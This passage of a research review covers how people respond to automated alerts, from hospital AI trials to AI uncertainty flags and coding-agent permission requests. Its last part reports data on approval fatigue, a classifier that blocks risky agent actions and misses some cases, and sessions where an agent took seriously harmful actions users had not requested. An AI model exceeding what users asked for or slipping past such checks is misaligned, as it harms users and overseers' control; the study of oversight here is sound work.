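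None of the alarm experiments described here varied whether participants could be blamed for mistakes. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it more tolerable to be wrong after following an alarm than after overriding it, but their participants lost only points. A direct test would keep the alarm and the payments the same but tell one of two groups that they would have to justify every missed fault to a panel. A third group could have to justify needless actions as well. If fear of blame drives over-intervention, the people answerable only for misses should act on more false alarms than the others.

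## AI alerts in hospitals: trials and before-and-after studies

The fetal monitor led to more operations, with no clear evidence that it prevented deaths or cerebral palsy. Hospitals have since introduced alerts for many other conditions, with similar results in some cases but not in others. This section starts with breast screening because radiologists have used two generations of software for the same task.

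### The first mammography software

The first generation of AI alerts, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on breast X-rays for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising tests on selected images. In a later test of this kind, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the marks. The cases included 31 women whose cancer had come to light only after a normal screening result. With the marks, radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these women's images, up from 32.2%. But they also called back more of the healthy women (23.9%, up from 16.9%), and all 19 called back more women overall. The software had marked something on 82% of the healthy women's images.

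In ordinary practice, the harm was clearer than the benefit. At seven US screening centres that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, the share of women called back for more tests rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The rate of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

Radiologists' use of the software grew anyway, from under 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 to 74% of those covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, by 2008. Medicare had raised its payments for the software in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report these figures in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, which compares 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and correctly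 cleared about 91.5% of women without cancer either way.

The extra callbacks at the early centres did not show up in the later, larger study. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the marks, as people in laboratory experiments learn to ignore a poor alarm. They had good reason to, because even if the software let them find 20% more cancers, which Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer. But the two studies covered different centres and mostly different equipment, so learning is only one possible explanation.

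More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. In earlier research, radiologists were less likely to notice a visible lesion if the software had not marked it, as would happen if they relied on the software to mark lesions. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the 107 radiologists' results because they come from a subgroup analysis. These radiologists also read most of their mammograms with the software, and the few they read without it may have been easier.

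### Modern AI in breast screening

The best evidence on the second generation comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

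The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

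| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Called back, no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI called back 83 more women and found 76 more cancers than radiologists without it, while doing 44% fewer readings. The results at the seven American centres were nearly the opposite.

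The benefit of finding the additional cancers is less clear. The rates in the table work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11 that could be due to chance (the ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18). If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen much more, so most of the 76 would probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Finding a cancer that early can save a woman's life, but it can also lead to treatment for a growth that would never have harmed her. Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance about unnecessary treatment, reporting that most of the extra cancers were invasive. In situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 45 to 68, but the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. The trial has not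 shown whether fewer women die when AI is used.

The software differs from the older kind, and so does the way radiologists use it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, their analysis of the first 80,000 women. The system uses deep learning, and its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. To avoid distracting readers with false marks, the trial team set it to show marks only on mammograms that scored 8 or more, about 30% of the total. Radiologists first looked at each image without the marks.

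The radiologists could also see the score, which changes how much evidence they should need before calling a woman back. They found cancer in one in 14 women who scored 10 and in about one in 5,000 who scored 7 or less, so a faint shadow that justifies a callback in the first group probably doesn't in the second. Lång and colleagues wanted radiologists to use the score this way, and describe the aim as taking advantage of "the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists called back 14.5% of the women who scored 10 and 1.2% of the others.

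The AI flagged 490 women as in roughly the top 1% of risk. Radiologists in the trial were told to call them all back except for obvious false positives, but they called back only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias, but warn that radiologists could come to rely on it too much over time.

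Better software may explain only part of the contrast with the United States. The Swedish radiologists called back about 2% of women, so they already had a much higher threshold for acting than the Americans, who called back more than 10%. Experienced specialists did most of the Swedish readings, all of which took place at one centre. The American studies did not assign women at random.

Evidence from other countries is similar but weaker. In Germany, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women and decided for themselves when to use AI. *PRAIM Studie* reports that they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with similar callback rates. If radiologists used AI more often when an image worried them, this comparison would overstate its benefit. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection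 rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other changes over the same years could have contributed.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, prevented automation bias by hiding the AI's result from the two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high AI score sent the mammogram to a joint review even if neither radiologist had seen a problem.

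### Kidney injury alerts

Mammography software analyzes an image that a radiologist was going to examine anyway, but an alert about a patient on a ward usually interrupts other work, and the next step may not be obvious.

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms of its own, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert in 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. The alert followed a simple rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For half the patients, it popped up when a doctor or other clinician who could write orders opened the record. For the others, the software logged the alert without showing it, as in the masked arms of the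 fetal monitoring trials.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluids ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Injury worsened, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |

Staff did slightly more, but patients' outcomes did not improve. Staff gave more fluids even though the alert did not suggest them. It linked to a menu of tests, and the researchers had left fluids off because they wanted only options with minimal risk. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that people who receive a warning without a remedy come up with their own.

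At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) died within 14 days when staff could see the alert, compared with 33 (8.6%) when they could not. The risk ratio was 1.82 (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), compared with 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) at the four teaching hospitals.

The researchers had planned to compare hospitals but decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. Still, a gap this large between teaching and non-teaching hospitals would be unusual if the alert had the same effect everywhere. The changes in care that Wilson and colleagues measured did not seem to explain the deaths. Wilson wondered in an interview whether staff had given too much fluid or become distracted, but *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (Medical Xpress, 2021) quotes Wilson as saying there was no "one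 clear culprit".

The trial's safety board could easily have missed the problem. It reviewed the data four times during the trial, but never separately for each hospital. The non-teaching hospitals had only 13% of the patients, so their results barely affected the total. The researchers had also decided they did not need consent, because they considered the alert very unlikely to affect patients' welfare. A hospital that switches on a similar alert without a trial would have even less chance of noticing harm.

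Later studies have mostly confirmed that these alerts change care more than they change outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of 2,208 patients that combined an alert with a set of recommended treatments. Staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients' kidneys did not recover better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pools 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more specialist consultations and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. The injury was less likely to get worse, however, and patients later took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys.

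Alerts aimed at a specific action may work better. Wilson's group later tested alerts that appeared only when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse, in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023). In the trial of more than 5,000 patients, doctors stopped the drugs significantly more often when they saw the alert, and one subgroup of patients did better, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). The subgroup benefit needs to be confirmed in another trial.

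### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment matters, so hospitals have invested heavily in alerts. The best-known failure involved a prediction model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

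The Michigan study measured the accuracy of the alerts, not what staff did with them. The largest randomised trial of how staff respond is SCREEN, which Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) report in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. It covered 60,055 admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a simple rule rather than AI, and went off when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion) within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

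The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All wards began with hidden alerts, and the researchers made the alerts visible on a few wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them. This design suits a hospital that wants to introduce the system everywhere, but patients with visible alerts tend to come from later months than patients with hidden ones.

That timing makes the result hard to interpret, because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the first waves of COVID-19. Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those with hidden alerts. After adjusting for ward and period, the researchers found that visible alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (confidence interval 7% to 23%). An adjustment was clearly necessary, since 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group arrived with COVID-19, compared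 with 5.2% in the other group. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on whether the statistical model separated the alerts' effect from the pandemic's.

Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials of intensive care, sets out what staff did for patients who triggered an alert:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
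| Blood lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Staff roughly doubled their use of early fluids, though six in seven patients with a visible alert still did not get them within 12 hours. These figures are unadjusted, so some of the increase may reflect sicker patients during the pandemic.

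There were also signs of harm, even after adjustment. With visible alerts, the odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher, the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher, and the odds of an emergency call for resuscitation were 24% higher. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. It would be odd for alerts to cause both more resuscitation calls and fewer deaths, unless staff were calling for help sooner. If the alerts did reduce deaths, they prevented about one for every 206 admissions, which would outweigh these harms. If the pandemic produced the reduction, the trial mainly shows that patients received more treatment with visible alerts.

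Records from England suggest that sepsis screening tools may reduce deaths. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined 718,000 patients treated between 2010 and 2020 by several NHS trusts, organisations that each run a group of hospitals. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced sepsis screening. Death rates were already changing before then, but two of the three trusts with screening tools still showed a significant reduction after the analysis allowed for this. The study did not assign the tools at random, so other improvements in sepsis care could explain part of the fall.

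### Heart tracings and nurses' concerns

Two randomised trials of AI alerts have reported clearer benefits. Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a system in Taiwan that read patients' electrocardiograms and warned doctors when the tracing suggested a high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors received the warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of those whose doctors did not. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The reduction was concentrated among patients with high-risk tracings, who also received more intensive care when their doctors were warned.

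The extra treatment and the benefit occurred in the same patients, as one would hope. However, the interval only just excludes no effect, and the trial took place within one hospital system.

The other trial tested an American system called CONCERN, which in effect alerts the rest of the team when a nurse is worried about a patient. Worried nurses tend to check on a patient more often and write more notes. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, explains that the software uses such patterns to predict which patients are about to get worse.

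Rossetti and colleagues (2025) assigned 74 wards and other hospital units to use the system or not, and reported the results for 60,893 hospital stays. Patients on units with the system had a 36% lower risk of death and shorter stays. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common on those units.

The protocol had listed those transfers among the bad outcomes that the system was supposed to reduce. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that staff moved patients to intensive care sooner. The alert would have seemed harmful if the trial had counted only transfers, which is a reason to measure both what staff do and how patients fare. The fall in deaths is remarkably large for a system that relies on what nurses already suspect. Because the trial assigned whole units together, differences between units could have exaggerated the effect, so it needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

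These two systems may have done better than the kidney alerts because staff could respond to them usefully. A patient with a dangerous heart tracing can go to intensive care, where staff can watch the heart and treat it, whereas acute kidney injury in general has no proven treatment. INFANT's reviewers reached a related conclusion about labour wards, where staff had often noticed the abnormal trace but then managed it badly. Comparing the trials can't test this explanation because they differ in too many other ways, including the accuracy of the alerts and the illnesses involved.

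### Drug alerts that doctors override

Drug-ordering software warns doctors when a drug might interact with another, trigger an allergy or exceed a safe dose. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

A high override rate may reflect alarm fatigue, but it may also mean that the alerts are poor. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient clinics. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years is using good judgement. The inappropriate overrides are the concern, but the overall rate counts both kinds together.

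A common remedy for overridden alerts is to make them harder to dismiss. This might reduce careless overrides, but it would also take up doctors' time and could push them into changing prescriptions that were fine. Removing the alerts that doctors nearly always override for good reason would be safer. The results for drug-specific kidney alerts suggest that doctors still respond to a warning when it concerns a patient with a current problem and a drug they can stop.

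### Whether doctors lose skill after working with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, ranks breast screening and colonoscopy as the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In randomised trials, doctors using AI found adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancerous, in more patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* points out that more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on that benefit.

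AI can also lead doctors to remove polyps needlessly. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Nobody yet knows whether finding more small polyps prevents deaths from bowel cancer.

Another concern is that doctors who get used to the prompts may do worse without them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes cannot explain the drop.

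This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The doctors' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI. Doctors who are rushed or tired may find fewer polyps whether or not they have worked with AI. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments did not capture.

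Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If AI normally helps, something else was probably lowering detection in the later period, such as the workload or a change in patients. A loss of skill could also explain the drop if it outweighed the help from the AI, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose that much skill.

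*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also urges caution about the finding. Training with AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

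A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them do colonoscopies without it. A general rise in workload would affect both groups equally because they would work over the same period. Researchers could then retest the doctors after a few months without AI to see whether any lost skill comes back.

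## AI uncertainty flags and approval requests: experiments and usage records

Hospital alerts warn about patients, but people who supervise an AI system also get signals about the AI itself, such as an answer that opens by expressing doubt, a case that a diagnostic program leaves to the doctor, or a coding agent's request for permission to run a command. Researchers have tested the first two in experiments, while the data on permission requests come mostly from one company's usage records.

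### Expressions of doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw an AI's answers, half of which were right. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, with "I'm not sure, but" in one group and the more impersonal "It's unclear, but" in the other. The researchers picked these flagged answers at random, so the flags were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

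When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants' agreement with it fell from 80.9% to 74.8% and their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Participants averaged about two minutes per question with or without these flags, although those who saw the impersonal wording spent longer on flagged answers (2.23 minutes) than on others (1.84). People who worked without AI were faster (1.57 minutes) and more accurate (74.2%). Their higher accuracy is less surprising given that the AI was wrong on half the questions.

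Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right. The table gives the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly.

| What participants saw | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 64.7 | 77.9 |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 33.0 | 88.5 |
| "I'm not sure" group, flagged answers | 52.0 | 89.2 |
| "I'm not sure" group, other answers | 43.6 | 92.2 |
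| "It's unclear" group, flagged answers | 48.0 | 83.1 |
| "It's unclear" group, other answers | 32.8 | 94.8 |

With the first-person wording, flags on wrong answers raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and flags on right answers lowered it by 3. With the impersonal wording, the figures were 15 and 12. Each figure is based on only four questions, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the differences between the two wordings may not replicate.

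Placing the flags better would not have helped much if people had kept responding to them in the same way. If the AI had expressed first-person doubt on every wrong answer and no right ones, accuracy would have averaged about 72%, compared with 71% for people without AI by the same calculation. In practice, people would probably respond more strongly once they learned that the flags were reliable.

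More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared four versions of the same AI answers to medical questions, each shown to 48 people. One version had no uncertainty information, one had a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, one had a score for each reasoning step, and one shaded the words with the highest model uncertainty. The groups did not differ clearly in accuracy or time taken.

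Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell them apart. Most words in an answer had little shading, which may have made the whole answer look reliable.

People who saw scores for each step opened the links supplied with the answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without consulting other sources. If so, participants replaced an independent check with one from the same model, much like a nurse who treats a program's reading of a trace as a second opinion.

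These results are less encouraging than those of Kim and colleagues, perhaps because the confidence scores were unreliable. Language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such cases in the experiment. Their participants also agreed with the AI less often to begin with, so there was less over-reliance to correct.

### Answers without a flag

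Kim and colleagues found little sign that flagging some of an AI's answers makes people trust the unflagged ones more, including the errors the system failed to flag. On unflagged wrong answers, participants did about as well as people whose AI never expressed doubt, or somewhat better, but still much worse than people without AI.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, also found that people did not rate an AI system's remaining answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. They showed 599 people 18 questions with answers from a system that never refused, refused twice or refused four times. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so higher ratings would not have been justified. A system that refused only when it was likely to be wrong would deserve more trust, but the experiment did not test whether people would learn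 to trust it more.

People may already treat an unflagged answer as a confident one. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw the opening words of answers to difficult questions about capital cities and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, but looked up about 90% of the answers that expressed doubt.

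Zhou and colleagues then had other groups of 25 play a 50-question game with points and feedback. When the wording matched the AI's accuracy, people learned to use it almost perfectly within about 20 questions. For another group, five early answers were wrong but worded as certain. That group later made the right choice only 86% of the time, even though the wording was accurate by then. They also began to rely on some answers worded as uncertain, all of which were wrong. A group that saw five early false flags recovered fully and later made the right choice 98% of the time.

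In this game, unjustified confidence did more lasting damage than unjustified doubt. The scoring may have contributed, because participants lost points for relying on a wrong answer but never for looking one up. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who were not trying, so the averages may overstate how well people learn such signals.

Users may also push developers towards fewer flags. Nahar and colleagues' participants recognised that false answers were less accurate than true ones but still found the false answers more satisfying than refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated unexplained refusals at about 1.2. A brief explanation raised the rating to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no clear difference when they were more frequent.

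Developers train AI models partly on human ratings, often using a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. Zhou and colleagues found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and expressions of doubt an average of −1.86. Training on scores like these would discourage uncertainty flags, whether or not they were correct.

### Handing a case to a person

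Some AI systems withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to a person. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that the person will decide as they would without the AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports experiments with wildlife conservation data that contradict this assumption. People's judgements improved significantly when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction.

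Doctors' responses were less favourable in Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The researchers gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and each condition required a different treatment. The clinicians first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the AI's wrong predictions.

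On the decisions where the program was likely to mislead them, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the program's predictions. Deferral recovered part of that loss, but clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat a condition significantly more often than clinicians working without AI. The increase occurred mainly among those who had not used AI in their own practice.

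Perhaps they treated the message like an alarm that hadn't gone off, reasoning that the program would have marked pneumonia if it had found any. Before starting, they had ticked a box acknowledging that the program might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition, but that may not have been enough to prevent this reading. McLaughlin and Spiess's case for a "don't know" option depends on it leaving people free to use their own judgement, and here the message seems to have changed that judgement.

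The error was also towards undertreatment, the opposite of over-intervention on a labour ward. One reason may be that nobody could blame these clinicians for a missed diagnosis in a survey. Jabbour and colleagues note that for breathing problems of this kind, a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one, so a modest gain in overall accuracy could still leave patients worse off.

The design favored deferral because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real program would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would hide more correct ones and show more wrong ones.

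### Permission requests in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention, which the company calls approval fatigue. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the share as 97%.

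Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had set up rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

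Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the comparison may partly reflect different kinds of users. The data cover people who signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions was an exceptionally heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Interruptions are also a weak measure of oversight. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the common reasons were obviously connected to preventing harm, though a correction could sometimes prevent it.

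The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are a kind of uncertainty flag, which should become more common as tasks get harder. Anthropic concedes that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The records don't measure how often a question prevented a mistake.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

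A 97% approval rate could mean that users are careless, that nearly all the requests are harmless, or both. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approved every request without reading would approve 100%. If 3% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who rejected 3% at random.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. A plan is easier to understand than a computer command, and rejecting one can improve the result even if nothing in it is dangerous. The contrast with commands therefore fits the idea that most command requests are not worth reading, but it does not show whether users would notice the rare one that is.

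To measure how often people reject dangerous requests, researchers have to plant requests they know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

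The testers clearly missed dangerous requests, but ordinary users may do better. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know the evaluation was about permission requests. The decline over a session looks like alarm fatigue, but testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

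Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which another AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including all but six of those that people rejected. Requiring approval from both the person and the automatic check would have stopped 943 (89.6%). Meyer and Kuchar predict this pattern when a weak detector is combined with a much stronger one.

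In earlier tests, the automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The company sells the product and benefits if people let it run for longer, so an independent repeat of the tester study would be valuable.

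Records from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people working on riskier projects may have preferred manual approval.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many users. The agent now returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users should therefore see far fewer requests, and a larger share of them should deserve attention. The planted-command method could show whether users read these rarer requests more carefully, which is still unknown.

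### Whether agents weaken their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people become worse at supervising agents the more they use them. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them, and the user has to judge them while trying to finish a project. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time they get less practice at the work itself and lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. If developers then train new models on these users' approvals, the models may learn from poor judgements.

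The idea builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something difficult goes wrong.

The argument combines a loss of attention with a loss of skill. The tester study supports a loss of attention within a session, with the reservations above. The evidence on skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from developers' own accounts. The drop in polyp detection among Polish doctors may reflect a loss of skill, but their heavier workload could also explain it. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they have not simply stopped watching, but this finding does not show whether they can still recognise a serious error.

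Researchers could test directly for lost skill by randomly assigning programmers to work with or without an agent for several months, then asking all of them to find planted errors in unfamiliar code. If the agent users found fewer errors even when they had plenty of time and knew what to look for, lost skill would be a better explanation than inattention.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to interrupt users only at carefully chosen points and to build displays that help them understand what the agent is doing. They want employers to teach people to recognise fatigue, rotate supervisors and preserve the skills the job requires. These remedies come from research on automation and human-computer interaction, so the case for using them with agents still rests largely on analogy.

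Experiments have tested approximations of two of the remedies. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants were more accurate when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, which is a mild form of interruption. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, participants saw a score for each step of the AI's reasoning, which should have helped them understand its answer. The scores left accuracy unchanged and reduced outside checking, so a clearer display can lead people to check less. Neither experiment involved an agent acting over many steps.

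Good supervision may also require a more manageable workload. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers drew 12 suggestions for designing oversight software from the group discussions, but did not test in the workshops whether these suggestions help people catch more errors.

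Gaube and colleagues distinguish supervising a system in real time from reviewing its behaviour over days or weeks. Such a review can lead developers to retrain or redesign the system. For coding agents, it could reveal a recurring dangerous command that users had approved without noticing. The review would come too late to save the first user's files, so it cannot replace checks on actions that are hard to reverse.

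Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Mitchell and colleagues also criticise repeated approvals, but they want developers to add friction where it prompts people to think. The tester study supports the criticism of repeated approvals but doesn't show where developers should add that friction.

### What Article 14 requires

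Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, watch for anomalies, and override or disregard the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated signal instead of one's own judgement.

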